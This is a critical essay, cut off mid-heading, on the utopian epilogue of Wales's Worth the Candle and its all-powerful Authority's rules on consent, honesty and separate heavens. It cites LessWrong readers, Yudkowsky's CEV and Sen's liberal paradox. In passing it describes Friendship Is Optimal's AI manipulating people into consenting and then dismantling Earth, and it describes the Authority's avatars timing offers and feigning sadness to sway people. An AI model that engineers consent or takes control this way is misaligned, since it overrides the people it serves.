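# Utopia and Godlike Power in the Ending of Alexander Wales's Worth the Candle

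## How the story gives its hero unlimited power

*Worth the Candle* is a web novel of about 1.5 million words by Alexander Wales, published in instalments between 2017 and 2021. Most of it is a fantasy adventure. Near the end its hero, a teenager called Juniper Smith, gains power over everything that exists and replaces the world with a great number of heavens ruled by a single mind, the Authority. An eight-chapter epilogue follows people into those heavens. Some people now read only the epilogue, as a picture of utopia.

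TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, lists *Worth the Candle* under "Trapped in Another World", stories in which an ordinary person wakes up somewhere magical. Wales writes rational fiction, a genre with its own forum on Reddit, r/rational. Writers in this genre give a world consistent rules, however magical, and let the characters get out of trouble by reasoning from what they know. A lucky accident or a rescue by the author counts as a fault. Wales complicates this for a rationalist reader by putting an author inside the story who can rescue anybody he likes.

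### The game and its promise

On Earth, Juniper was the game master when he and his friends in Kansas played tabletop role-playing games. Each player in such a game plays one hero, while the game master invents the world, plays everyone else in it and decides the outcome of whatever the heroes attempt. According to the novel's character page on TV Tropes, running these games was the main joy of Juniper's life until his best friend Arthur died. Eight months later, he finds himself in Aerb, a dangerous world assembled from campaigns he invented. He has what Podium Audio, the audiobook's publisher, calls a "game system on his soul", and he masters whatever he sets out to learn faster than any real student could.

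The Dungeon Master created Aerb, can do anything in it, and runs it the way Juniper used to run his tabletop games. He suggests to Juniper that he might become a god by reaching the end of the game, and nobody gets a firmer promise than that. Amaryllis, the party's chief strategist and later Juniper's wife, prays to the Dungeon Master almost every night but has never spoken with him, so she has only Juniper's word for the offer.

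Juniper has two reasons to want unlimited power. The dead on Aerb can end up in the hells, where creatures called infernals torture them, and he intends to stop this. He also wants to find Arthur, who came to Aerb centuries before Juniper did, became the legendary King Uther, and then disappeared.

Late in the novel Juniper dies and goes to the hells himself. Amaryllis spends about three years getting him out, using the kind of reasoning that runs through the whole ending. No one has ever left the hells. She treats this as a fact about the world and, worse, as a fact about the story, which means any escape will have to be dramatic and require a sacrifice. She settles on a route through the Outer Reaches, a realm of concepts whose inhabitants insert things into Aerb. The easiest way in is to become famous enough to exist as a concept in the public mind, and by luck she is already working on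 mass-producing televisions and controls what they show. Once inside, she inserts an exit into one of the hells.

Before going down to fetch him, Amaryllis writes a farewell letter because she expects to die in the attempt. In it she admits that the next step makes "no sense on the object level". To beat Fel Seed, a villain from one of Juniper's old campaigns, she plans to drop an antimatter bomb on his city, which will almost certainly end rune magic throughout the world. She is willing to lose it because of a hint that one boy says he heard from a god. The escape works, the bomb goes off, and Amaryllis survives, but rune magic is lost.

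### Down the Long Stairs

One place remains to search for Uther. Wales opens the last stretch in Chapter 237, "Long Story Short", with a flashback to Juniper handing his friends a mock army manual for a new campaign, the Long Stairs, in which a secret branch of the American military sends five-person teams into an endless series of rooms. The connections between the rooms keep changing, so nobody can map them. Instead, the teams use clues like hinges and furniture to judge what probably lies behind the next door.

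They also obey rules that nobody can explain. An analyst reading old reports notices that every team that met a white mouse killed it within five minutes. The army tests this by ordering half the teams to spare the mouse. The number of those teams that are wiped out nearly doubles, and after two weeks the army abandons the test and makes killing the mouse its first protocol. Amaryllis has been living on Aerb in much the same way. She has worked out what the story rewards, and she does it without being able to explain why it works.

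Before the party sets off, Juniper tells his companions that the people they meet in the Long Stairs will come into being when a door opens and vanish when the party leaves, except for other explorers and the inhabitants of a few fixed areas. According to the mock manual, the people who appear and vanish this way show a "coherent but false understanding of the world" when interrogated.

Ten chapters, which Goodreads dates from 6 to 17 July 2021, cover the descent and its outcome. The party finds Uther, but Juniper, who has come through death and hell for his friend, gets only a goodbye in the run of chapters that ends with "Long Live the King". One listener to HPMOR Podcast's *Not Everything Is A Clue*, a chapter-by-chapter discussion of the novel, pointed out the irony that Uther preaches acceptance of one's "shitty life" while in complete rebellion against his own. Another wrote about Raven,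 who has loved Uther since she was twelve. He parts from her with a stock phrase, the way he used to talk to her when she was too young to join the grown-ups, and the listener found this crueller than anger would have been.

The listener who noticed Uther's hypocrisy also thought the search had never really been about Arthur. In this listener's view, school friends feel irreplaceable because children don't know they can make friends anywhere, and Juniper needed his own permission to move on. Amaryllis had reached nearly the same view before the party went in. She had guessed that the Dungeon Master was telling a story about letting go, but she kept quiet because saying so might have spoiled it. Juniper did not know that this was the theme until she told him afterwards.

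### The Dungeon Master's answer

In "Reflection at the End," Juniper faces the being who made Aerb, including its hells. Listeners discussed the being's central admission on the HPMOR Podcast page for that chapter and the next. One of them quotes it as "You're a character in a story, Joon."

This answer to the charge of having made a world full of torture has some force, and Juniper is badly placed to dismiss it. A novelist who writes a dungeon scene has hurt no one. Juniper spent years inventing plagues and massacres to entertain his friends, and Aerb is made of them. But the answer works only from outside Aerb. Inside it, the pain of the dead is as real as Juniper's grief for Arthur. If their pain does not count because they are only characters, then neither does his grief, or the happiness of anyone in the heavens he is about to build. Wales had raised a smaller version of the same problem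 nine chapters earlier, with the people in the Long Stairs who last only as long as a door stays open.

The same listener also tried to excuse the Dungeon Master by treating him as Wales himself. If the author worked out roughly, in advance, what Juniper would want at the end, he would have known all along that Juniper would abolish the hells. He could have acted on this from the beginning, so that the torment never took place in any detail, even inside the story. The listener preferred to imagine the damned as actors who had been pretending from the start. This ingenious reading has some support, because when Juniper later looks into Aerb's past, he finds in places only the Dungeon Master's notes for things that never happened. It is harder to reconcile with the chapters in which Juniper is in the hells himself, and it would mean that the wrong that drives him through the whole novel was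 staged.

Juniper judges the Dungeon Master less harshly than one might expect. Amaryllis pictures the Dungeon Master as someone very like Juniper but in his thirties, nostalgic for old campaigns, and she believes he let Arthur sink into misery on purpose, or at least thought it fitting. Over breakfast on the first morning of the new world, she teases Juniper with the closing lines of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, replacing Big Brother's name with the Dungeon Master's. The joke is barbed, since Orwell's hero comes to love Big Brother only after his torturers have broken him. Juniper replies that he does not love the Dungeon Master, but it is hard to hate someone too much when you can see yourself in him.

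As a god, Juniper sees all of Aerb at once, including its distant past and possible futures, and can change any of it. But his position is not secure, because he and Amaryllis have no way to stop the Dungeon Master from intervening. When he asks her whether the story is over, she says yes, unless the Dungeon Master decides otherwise. Both think the Dungeon Master has finished with them, and Juniper's sense of his presence fades over the following years.

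### One Juniper becomes two

Juniper freezes the world while he plans how to remake it, which takes him an enormous amount of time. He unfreezes certain people to ask their advice and also consults avatars of his companions. Then he splits off a part of himself and returns it to his friends as though he had never left. He removes that part's memories of having been a god, except for a few he thinks important. The rest of him stays in power as the Authority.

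The smaller Juniper gets the same treatment as everyone else. Transition Services, the Authority's messengers to each person in the old world, explain the new arrangements to him and his friends as a group. There is a party, and he and Amaryllis have a house built, where they go to sleep although neither needs to any more. When he later researches the life of a long-dead adventurer, the Authority limits what he can see to protect the privacy of the dead, and he has to petition to have somebody brought back to life. The ruler's scruples, chiefly about informed consent, still apply to him although he was once the ruler himself.

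This lets Wales keep a narrator who can still be curious, or worried by how perfect his wife looks while she sings about bacon. It also separates the man who enjoys the happy ending from the mind that has to administer it. That mind keeps some trace of the boy. In the version of the epilogue that later appeared for newcomers, an avatar heals a ward full of sick children in an instant. The Authority had imagined this scene many times before its ascension, always with the avatar visibly furious that such a ward had ever existed. It now leaves the fury out because seeing it would not help the children.

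### Whether he earned it

An obvious complaint, by the standards of rational fiction, is that the characters win by guessing what an all-powerful storyteller would like to see, and the storyteller then gives them the prize. Wales has Amaryllis share this worry. She could ask an assistant, the servant that the Authority gives each person, to examine her old decisions and tell her whether the great gamble was sound, but she does not want to know. The thought that she may have chosen wrongly and "was rewarded for it" makes her shiver.

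The stakes also seem lower in hindsight. In her farewell letter, Amaryllis gives Juniper her consent to recreate her if he becomes a god, and she later remarks that her death mostly would not have mattered. Once Juniper can become a god, nearly every loss along the way can be undone. The one exception is his goodbye to Arthur, which omnipotence does not simply reverse. The epilogue does include an Arthur, but he is a sixteen-year-old who has lived none of King Uther's life, and Juniper does not regard him as quite the same person. If Juniper earns anything, he earns it by giving up the reunion he came for, and readers who are not moved by that scene will probably feel that he was simply given his power.

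Most readers who rated the volume that ends with "Reflection at the End" on Goodreads liked it. Of its 82 ratings, 38 are five stars, 25 are four, and four are one or two. These readers had stayed for more than two hundred chapters, so they were probably inclined to like it, and the volume stops before the epilogue, so their ratings don't cover the heavens. Petar Stoykov, who reviewed it there in Bulgarian in March 2022, complained that the book consists mainly of conversations, which become tiresome, and that Wales ties up the side plots hastily and without much thought. He felt that Wales had put all his effort into the main plot. He called its ending surprising, the high point of Wales's philosophy of existence and morality, and worth thinking through even for someone who disagrees with the details.

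The Dungeon Master's admission that Juniper was a character divided people in a different way. A listener's reply on the HPMOR Podcast page suggests that it took at least one of the podcast's hosts out of the story. The listener accepted that the admission was true but went on imagining Juniper as a real person.

### Readers who skipped the novel

The epilogue found a second audience among people who think about the long-term future, who at first heard about it secondhand. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and writes the blog Cold Takes, had published his own sketches of a good future and asked readers for fictional utopias. In *Utopia links*, he included the eight-chapter epilogue among their suggestions. He said he had not read it because of its length, but that it seemed from one reader's description to have a lot in common with his own attempt.

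The adaptation removes that obstacle. With Wales's permission, an admirer of the novel reworked the epilogue into six chapters for people who don't know the plot, and announced it on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In the announcement, the admirer also recommended other visions of the future, including Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay came out in October 2024, so the announcement came at least three years after Wales finished the novel.

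The adapter wanted to make the epilogue readable by itself and to avoid spoiling the novel for anyone who might still read it. The adapter therefore replaced Aerb with an Earth that has dwarves and magic, and changed other details so that what looks like a spoiler may not be one. The opening chapter needed the least work because it barely involves the main cast. The adapter cut one chapter, in which someone volunteers for torture, because they thought it was hard to adapt and not very informative about utopia.

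The larger omission is the 246 chapters before the epilogue. A newcomer meets the Authority on the day it takes over, without knowing about the boy who lost his friend or the bargain that put him in charge. One LessWrong reader found the outcome annoying because some entity had come out on top, when people could each have received a share of the power and negotiated a settlement.

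## Informed consent as the limit on an all-powerful ruler

Nobody can overrule the Authority, so the only limits on it are those it chooses. On the day of the takeover, an avatar from Transition Services tells a suspicious university teacher that the Authority's chief values are happiness, freedom and informed consent. Of these, consent limits its actions most. The Authority will do almost anything for a person so long as everyone affected understands and agrees to it, and it is open about the cases in which it acts without waiting for agreement.

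Juniper had reasons to care about consent long before he became a god. The Second Empire, one of Aerb's former governments, believed it was serving the greater good and reduced the world's population by almost seven billion. TV Tropes notes that Juniper is regularly tempted to repeat its mistakes. Bethel, a magical house with a mind and later a body of her own, tried to seduce him and would not accept his refusal, and he altered his own mind to cope with the aftermath. The game also had a setting that would kill him automatically if he met a fate worse than death. He switched it off because he did not know who would decide what counted as one.

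In the heavens, Bethel can no longer enter people's dreams or look inside their bodies as she pleases. She finds this partly a relief.

### What the Authority promises

The Authority does not read anyone's mind without permission. This prevents it from predicting much of the future, because what people will do depends on what they think. It planned the heavens while the world was frozen and Juniper was taking advice, but many of them only really take shape after the takeover, as people open their minds and the Authority learns what they want.

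The Authority also promises never to lie. An avatar in the adaptation explains that it has locked itself into certain rules because, if it broke one, "people would worry every time thereafter". That seems right, since an assistant that lied only when a lie was kind would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether their neighbours were real. The Authority could most easily have minimised suffering by putting each person in a private world full of actors without telling them, but it refuses because people have a right to the truth.

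The promise is narrower than it sounds, though, because a thespian admits to being one only if somebody asks. When the teacher turns down an offer to stop his body language from giving away his thoughts, the avatar looks sad for a moment. Avatars have no feelings, so the look is presumably meant to affect him.

The Authority punishes nobody. In the adaptation, Randall Vox is furious to learn that Joyce, who did him some terrible wrong, will get a heaven like everyone else. The avatar replies that nothing anyone does deserves punishment. The Authority will stop Joyce from causing more harm and try to correct whatever in his personality led him to cause it. The avatar doesn't say whether Joyce may refuse the correction. If the rule about minds is to hold, he must be able to refuse, in which case the Authority can only keep him away from potential victims.

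Randall gets a thespian of Joyce to beat to death. He asks whether Joyce could have one of him, and the avatar says that the Authority would not offer it. Randall calls this selective law. The avatar answers that there are no laws, only things the Authority will or won't do, and that the Authority can judge each case on its merits. Citizens can rely on the Authority's character and the few promises it has made, but they have no court to go to.

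### When the Authority acts first

The largest exception to the consent rule comes in the first instant, when the Authority feeds the hungry, cures the sick and heals the wounded. It asks first where it can, but in some cases it judges the answer too obvious to wait for. In the adaptation, the avatar who has just cured a ward of children tells them, "If you want us to make you sick again, let us know." This exception is hard to object to because the Authority's guess is nearly always right and the patient can reverse it.

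Garrett Voss, a poor man who sleeps in a wire-mesh cubicle, is a harder case. An accident damaged his skull, and he has not thought clearly since. An avatar asks whether he would like to think easily again, and he nods. The Belmont Report, a US commission's 1979 statement of ethics for research on human beings, requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for valid consent. Garrett cannot properly comprehend the offer until the treatment has worked, though he weeps with joy afterwards. Most people would heal him anyway, relying on a guess about what he would say if he could understand the question.

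Animals can't consent. The Authority moves them all to heavens of their own and replaces those in the old world with thespians that feel no pain. When this surprises the teacher, the avatar asks whether he would stop animals from suffering if he could. He supposes so, but it seems to him a misplaced priority. That complaint has little force against a mind that can do everything at once, though it would be fair against a government with a budget.

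Births are different because the Authority overrules people who are able to decide for themselves. Nobody in the old world can become pregnant without petitioning the Authority. Mark Perperson, a wary man in the adaptation, asks whether this violates autonomy and free will. The avatar agrees that it does, but justifies the rule on the grounds that people cannot consent to being created, and that as children they don't understand enough to consent to what happens to them. Children in the old world often suffered deformities, illness and abuse.

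Juniper and Amaryllis, too, need permission to become parents. In *Epilogue 4*, "The Ongoing Adventures of Valencia the Red", Amaryllis announces that she is pregnant and says the Authority has approved them as parents, which "puts a limit on how bad we can be".

The Authority's stated reason for its rule on births, that a child can't consent to being born, doesn't quite support the rule. If lack of consent settled the matter, the Authority would have to forbid every birth, but it allows those it believes are good on balance for parents and child. It is weighing people's happiness, and the child's inability to consent only explains why it thinks it may step in.

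The same judgement lets the Authority take children from parents who harm them. Mark feels a chill when he realises this. The avatar points out that governments already do this, and that the Authority can do it without delays, bureaucracy or false positives because it has perfect information about everything except closed minds. That is a large exception when the question is how a parent feels about a child. A parent who loses a child to a government can also appeal to a judge, but here they can appeal only to the mind that made the decision.

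Bringing back the dead is one of the few things the Authority says it doesn't do lightly. In the adaptation, Perrina Wharf has prayed for her dead son for three years, and within ten minutes of hearing about the new order she demands him back. The avatar says it first has to establish whether his return would be a net good. This means talking to his father, his friends and the extended family, because it may not look into their heads, and it can't talk to them all while the transition is under way. It estimates three hours. Perrina asks who else could possibly need a say, then says she doesn't want to experience the wait. Her son is suddenly standing in front of her, just as he was on the day he died.

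The Authority could have produced the boy at once, so the three-hour delay comes entirely from asking people. Even so, the avatar promises only to hear them out, and it could find a "net good" despite a father's objection. The avatar doesn't mention asking the boy, who had no chance to leave written consent as Amaryllis did in her farewell letter. Perrina skips the wait by interrupting the avatar during a sentence that begins "It's important that you understand".

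### The teacher's objection

The university teacher, whom the adaptation calls Mercen Honth, is the best critic of all this within the story. The avatar walks into his lecture and his students vanish one by one. He points out that nobody asked the students. The avatar replies that consent requires information, and that Transition Services exists to provide it quickly and calmly. Mercen calls the vanishing a show of force. He argues that power coerces even when nobody uses it, because the threat of its use is present throughout the conversation.

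The avatar concedes the point. It says a power dynamic was unavoidable and that it seemed better to be open about it. The Authority will give Mercen some power if he asks, within limits it sets, but the imbalance will remain.

He also accuses it of bribing the students. This may be the stronger charge, since the Authority threatens no one. The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which works by threats, from undue influence, which works by excessive rewards, and counts both against consent. The reward here is heaven, which is as large as any ever offered. But researchers worry that large rewards tempt people to accept a danger they would otherwise refuse, and the students, as far as Wales shows, are in no danger.

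The healing of Mercen's bad leg shows more clearly how the Authority gets its way. Early on, the avatar offers to heal the leg, and he refuses. Later it admits that it expected him to refuse and made the offer for the sake of the conversation. After answering many of his questions, it offers again. He remarks that it must now expect a yes, it agrees, and he accepts. His consent is real at every step, but the avatar decides when to ask and can predict the answer. It also tells him that the names "high" and "low" for the heavens are meant to sway people towards the high ones.

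Mercen asks for proof that the Authority rules everything it claims to rule. The avatar asks what he would accept as proof, and he never says. A LessWrong reader, whose comment on the story opens with "Horror", saw the same difficulty, that people under such a power can't trust even their own memories or emotions. The promises about minds and lies matter a lot if the Authority keeps them, but nobody else could ever check whether it does.

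### Everything in one day

Sonia, another character in the adaptation, accepts the aims but objects to the speed, and asks why people couldn't be eased into the changes. The avatar, whom she calls Roj, answers that this would mean easing them out of suffering, and that those who suffer most would not want to wait. She suggests spreading the changes over a day or more. Roj says that the Authority was always going to empty the hospitals, take people out of jobs they hated, rescue abused children and start on the dead as soon as it could. According to Roj, doing only this would have caused disorder to spread through the rest of society, so the Authority did everything together.

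Much of this is convincing. A hospital has no purpose once nobody is ill, and a factory can't run when its workers have left for paradise. But Juniper had already stopped the world to plan, and presumably nobody starved or burned while it stood still. He could have woken people a village at a time and spent a thousand years asking what they wanted. He did wake some for advice, but he picked them himself. People woken among frozen neighbours would still have been bargaining with a god, as a defender could point out, but at least they would have done so before the result was in place.

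This is roughly what the annoyed LessWrong reader wanted in asking for a settlement among people who each held some power. Another commenter, thinking of the real universe and its finite resources, argued that millions of people would each ask for millions of galaxies and some would make themselves supernaturally charismatic to gain followers. Somebody would have to ration the galaxies and stop people from hacking each other's minds, so even a negotiated settlement seems to need an enforcer if it is to hold. The annoyed reader had partly allowed for this and would have accepted an entity that approximated the negotiation.

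### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later founded LessWrong, described an entity of that general kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines someone who picks box A hoping to find a diamond that is in box B. In one sense the person wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition". His proposed AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, without first asking people as they are now whether they approved.

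The Authority would tell the person where the diamond is and ask again. It acts on a guess about someone's wishes only with that person's permission. There are exceptions, and the healing of the first instant is a large one.

Both approaches can go wrong. Yudkowsky's AI might impose a future that no living person recognises as their wish, and the Authority will grant requests that a wiser version of the person might have delayed. Sutsu Su, a student in the adaptation, interrupts the avatar's explanation of informed consent to demand intelligence, wisdom, beauty and every language. She lets it read her mind, and moments later she is among the first people in the high heavens. She is probably delighted, but the mind that could have reconsidered the request no longer exists in its old form.

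### The comparison with *Friendship Is Optimal*

One LessWrong reader dismissed the whole arrangement as *Friendship Is Optimal* without the ponies that make the dystopia obvious. *Friendship Is Optimal* is a 2012 story by Iceman about an AI that runs a computer game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and aims to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. The AI may not move a person's mind into its digital pony world without consent, so it persuades people to agree, and it is much better at persuading than they are at resisting. Nearly everyone eventually agrees and is happy, and the AI then takes the Earth apart to build more computers.

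The comparison is a good one because both rulers have to ask for consent. In this reader's view, when the Authority talks of consent, it means that it will keep its power and people will agree to its use. Wales does give people more room to say no. The Authority keeps the old world going for those who want to stay, and it doesn't ask to see a mind when it expects a refusal. Nobody presses Mark to leave, and he would have liked to keep his old home. But he learns that thespians will replace the neighbours who leave and that there will be no new children without a petition, so he chooses a lower heaven to get away from the actors.

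Someone asked the critics what a better approach would look like, given that a superintelligence exists. One commenter answered that they would rather be the superintelligence than be subject to it. Juniper solves the problem this way, but only one person at a time can do so. Another reader said they had been subject to power all their life and found nothing in the story worse than the society they already lived in. The adapter agreed that the Authority was scary, but thought the real future probably would be too, with less reason to expect it to be kind.

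### Pain and suffering

Another LessWrong reader thought the story naive about the difference between pain and suffering, because a runner can enjoy a run while their legs burn, and a person in perfect health can be miserable. The adapter replied that the Authority lets people feel pain if they want to, and doubted that anyone else should have to.

*Epilogue 4* illustrates this through the family of Valencia, one of Juniper's old companions, whom demons possessed for most of her life. Visitors now need her consent or her husband's to enter her home, except in emergencies. Juniper gives her small daughter Amy a magic cape. Amy uses it to leap into the air, falls nearly twenty feet, gets up without a scratch and says "Ow". Juniper tenses because he had not known she could feel pain. Valencia explains that Amy had read about pain in books and asked to try it, and that the Authority allowed it,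 but only at a very low level and in specific circumstances. Valencia thinks a little pain after a mistake may be grounding.

The Authority treats pain as something a person might reasonably want, but Juniper balks because he thinks Amy is too young. He has a point, since the Authority controls births partly because children cannot give informed consent. Amaryllis has noticed before that when he disagrees with the Authority, he usually "agrees with the general principle but not the logical conclusion".

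Valencia and her husband have a harder decision to make about Amy's sister, who has startled easily since she was a baby. They have discussed petitioning the Authority on her behalf, presumably to make her less fearful, or perhaps talking to her about it. In the meantime, Juniper has given her a sword that can hurt only monsters, which appear only if she goes looking for them. He first checked with the Authority, which predicted from the information it was allowed to see that the sword would do her good.

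## Many heavens instead of one perfect world

Amy's sister will meet monsters only if she goes looking for them, and the Authority treats hardship in general much the same way. It builds a great many heavens with different amounts of labour, danger and change. People choose which one to live in.

The avatars sort these places into low, middle and high heavens. Each heaven has its own rules, and the levels mainly help people tell each other what sort of place they live in. In the lowest, the Authority supplies nothing after the initial settlement, so people do all the work themselves, and they can injure and kill each other. In the middle heavens, food is plentiful and people have complete control of their bodies, but their work still has some value. They can also edit their minds. In *Epilogue 7*, "Multitudes", some declare that they no longer wish to be angry, the Authority asks whether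 they are sure, and the anger is gone. The high heavens suit people who want to go much further, like the student Sutsu Su, who asked for every improvement at once.

The old world also continues. The Authority takes over its institutions but runs them only about as well as competent mortals could. It prevents natural disasters there but normally refuses requests.

People decide for themselves whether to move from one level to another, with advice from an assistant. The Authority sets some limits on movement so that each heaven continues to suit the people who chose it. The avatar who explains this gives no example, but a village where people grow their own food would not last long if visitors from the high heavens kept bringing free food.

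The advice varies with the listener. Two hours after the old world ends, Clarabell Brown lies on a beach and says she can't see how anyone could hate this. Her assistant agrees and makes fun of people who obsess over what is real. At around the same time, another avatar of the same mind is talking patiently to such a person. Clarabell enjoys the mockery, which is presumably why she gets it, but people who pick different heavens may be hearing different opinions of each other.

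### The man who dislikes every option

Mark Perperson, who objected to the rule on births, would most like the old world to go on as it was, with real neighbours. The Authority can't arrange this without keeping the neighbours there. It replaces each person who leaves with a thespian to keep the amount of labour in the old world the same. The thespians are not model citizens, but they never hurt anyone.

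Replacing the people who leave with thespians gives those who remain a reason to leave too. When Mercen Honth, the university teacher, dismisses the thespians as fake people, the avatar replies that he can go on teaching, but that they would already make up about forty percent of his students. It expects eighty percent of the students to have left for the heavens by the time he and the avatar finish talking. Each departure makes the old world a little less real for people like Mark, and some of them will leave for that reason. Mark has lost his home even though nobody has done anything to him without his consent.

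The avatar suggests one of the lowest heavens, where he could have his apartment unchanged on his own plot of land, a job like his present one and neighbours who think as he does. He asks whether the animals would be fake, and learns that they would be real, though different in some ways. There would be pregnancies, including accidental ones in some of these heavens. He accepts, but he calls what the Authority is doing to the old world a "mockery" and is uncomfortable saying the word "heaven".

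### Withdrawing consent to injury

Mark notices another problem before he agrees. The people of the lowest heavens consent to the risk of pain, but they can withdraw that consent at any time and for any reason, though anyone who does must leave. So the danger is never quite the same as the danger he knew. A LessWrong reader who called the story a horror made the same complaint, arguing that people who can take back a stake never risked it in the first place.

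Someone answered that you could ask the Authority to look into your mind and check whether you would ever back out. The first reader replied, with some sarcasm, that this had removed the illusion of free will. Another reader wanted no stakes at all, and found it exhausting that so much of life is already a gamble.

The complaint goes a bit too far, because people who leave still lose something. Someone who has spent twenty years on a farm risks losing the farm and the neighbours, even if they don't risk their life. A worse problem is that the loss falls on the wrong person. If your neighbour breaks your arm and you want to get away from them, you are the one who has to move. The inhabitants could perhaps set up courts and throw the neighbour out first, but the avatar doesn't mention any courts.

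### The private worlds that the Authority refuses

The Authority ruled out deceptive private worlds to protect people's right to the truth. Such a world would have spared Mark all this, because he could have stayed on a copy of his old street and never known that his neighbours were actors.

The refusal has serious drawbacks, because real people still meet and can reject, humiliate and bore one another. In the adaptation, the Authority expects politics and large agreements between groups, because people will form factions and differ in what they value.

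Honesty also limits which wishes the Authority can grant. An honest ruler has to disappoint anyone whose wish depends on a real person who wants something else, while one willing to deceive could appear to grant the wish without the wisher ever finding out.

### The Utopia Incompleteness Theorem

According to the adaptation, the Authority often thought before its ascension that utopia was impossible, because a world that suited one person perfectly would always be a dystopia for somebody else. It later found a proof and named the result the Utopia Incompleteness Theorem. The story gives no definitions or steps for the proof, so the theorem is only an assertion. Its support comes from characters such as Mark and Clarabell, who could hardly agree on one world.

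Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A world with one inhabitant doesn't have to be anyone's dystopia, and neither does a village where everyone likes the same things. Even people with very different tastes can have wishes that don't conflict, as long as those wishes concern only their own lives. Clarabell's beach might appal Mark, but he doesn't have to live on it. If all wishes were like that, separate heavens would satisfy everyone and the theorem would be false.

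Separate heavens can't satisfy two people whose wishes contradict each other, even with unlimited power. Randall Vox wants Joyce, the man who wronged him, to suffer, and Joyce presumably doesn't want to. However far apart the Authority puts them, Randall will still know that the real Joyce is in a heaven somewhere. Beating a thespian to death may relieve Randall's anger, but it doesn't fulfill his wish.

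This supports the weaker theorem that some combinations of wishes can't all come true. It doesn't make Joyce's happiness a dystopia for Randall, who suggests that he may be more reasonable after the beating. With his permission, the Authority could also remove his desire for revenge, and then both men would have what they wanted. The story doesn't address whether this would count as giving Randall his utopia. If it does count, and everyone agrees to such changes, even the weaker theorem would matter much less.

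### Sen's two readers

The economist Amartya Sen proved a real theorem of a similar kind. Neither Wales nor the LessWrong readers mention it, but it puts Randall's problem in a form that can be checked.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into a ranking for society can meet three conditions without sometimes producing a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The first condition is that the rule must work whatever people happen to prefer. The second, which economists call the Pareto condition, is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society must prefer it too. The third is that at least two people must each have some private matter on which their own preference settles society's, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their back or their belly.

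His example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude forced to. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their full rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
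|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The problem appears when the outcomes are compared two at a time. Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business, so society must prefer that nobody reads it. Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business, so society must prefer that Lewd reads it. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so society must prefer that too. Society therefore ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading, Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. Whichever outcome it picks, another one ranks higher. According to an article on Econlib, an economics website, this "ties the liberal society in knots".

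A circle can also arise when the two private matters don't overlap. Suppose there are four outcomes, w, x, y and z. Ann ranks them in that order and decides between x and y. Bob ranks them y, z, w, x and decides between z and w. Ann chooses x over y, and Bob chooses z over w. Both prefer w to x and y to z. Society therefore ranks w above x, x above y, y above z and z above w.

If Prude and Lewd each had a heaven and a copy of the book, Prude would burn his and Lewd would read his. Each would get his way about his own reading, but both would prefer a world in which Prude read the book and Lewd didn't. More land and more books wouldn't help, because each man's preferences are partly about what the other reads. The deceptive private worlds would have worked, because Lewd could watch an actor blush while reading the novel, and Prude could admire a neighbour who would never open it.

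The Authority avoids Sen's circle by giving up the Pareto condition where it conflicts with somebody's control of their own life. Some philosophers answer Sen in a similar way, by applying unanimous preference to the choice of a code of rights, and to what people choose within it, instead of to every outcome. Prude could also agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to. But Prude would rather nobody read it, so he would want to stop as soon as Lewd had kept his promise, and someone would have to enforce the deal.

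Sen's result matches Wales's theorem only loosely. Sen showed that no rule of this sort works for some combinations of preferences, whereas the Authority claims that one person's utopia is always another's dystopia. If Prude and Lewd cared only about their own reading, there would be no circle. Prude may also disapprove of what Lewd reads in another heaven without living in anything like a dystopia.

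### What stays scarce

Mercen insists to the avatar that something will always be scarce. He tries one example after another, but the Authority can cut hair, paint pictures and make land. He argues that only so many restaurants fit in the middle of a city, and learns that the Authority can warp space to put every restaurant one step from downtown. The restaurants will still compete for customers and word of mouth, though, and the avatar admits that attention remains limited, along with other social and emotional parts of life.

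Lurida Vane, a thief in the adaptation, gets a fuller list when she asks what is left to steal. She could take an object that people value because it is the original, with a history the Authority can vouch for. She could poach someone's friends, or cheat a person out of an experience they were looking forward to. She could do these things only to people who have declined protection. The avatar also offers her a heaven with about a thousand real people, including investigators, because it doesn't think she would enjoy stealing without the risk of getting caught.

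Affection is harder to come by. In *Epilogue 7*, Amaryllis visits Bethel, the living house, so punctually every week that Bethel suspects the visits are marked in a calendar. When Amaryllis invites her on the trip that Juniper's old party takes twice a year, Bethel believes Amaryllis expects her to refuse, and she turns the invitation down. Bethel is also no longer rare, because anyone can have a magical house by asking for one. She thinks only her history is still unique.

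Bethel used to be able to speed up time for other people, but the Authority generally forbids anyone to live two hours while everyone else lives one, because it fears a race to the bottom. Wales doesn't spell out how the race would go, but probably a musician who practised for ten years in the space of one would get ahead of the others, who would then have to speed up too to keep the attention they had. Eventually everyone would be living faster and nobody would have gained an advantage. Requiring consent wouldn't prevent this, because each musician would gladly agree to the first step. The Authority makes exceptions case by case, and lets people do two things at once through a temporary clone or shared memories. Someone with a clone could learn the violin and the piano in the same year, but couldn't fit two years of violin into it.

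Another scene, set on one of the party's trips, circulates anonymously. It matches "Multitudes" on the twice-yearly trips but may not be by Wales, so it is best read as an illustration of his rules. When a companion demands a list of the least awesome things about heaven, Juniper answers "Other people". Raven, who loved Uther from girlhood, has been living for months with a thespian made to resemble him. The thespian doesn't have all of Uther's memories, because that would require his consent. It has Raven's memories of him and the public record, and unlike Uther, it respects her and wants to stay.

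Juniper thinks this is a bad end for Raven. Raven says she had her assistant build in points of conflict so that she would eventually see through the illusion, and three months ago she asked for her pleasure in it to fade faster. She is getting bored, as she intended. She can spend as much time with the copy as she likes, but she has also asked to meet the sixteen-year-old Arthur, who refused twice before he agreed.

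### Status in a finite universe

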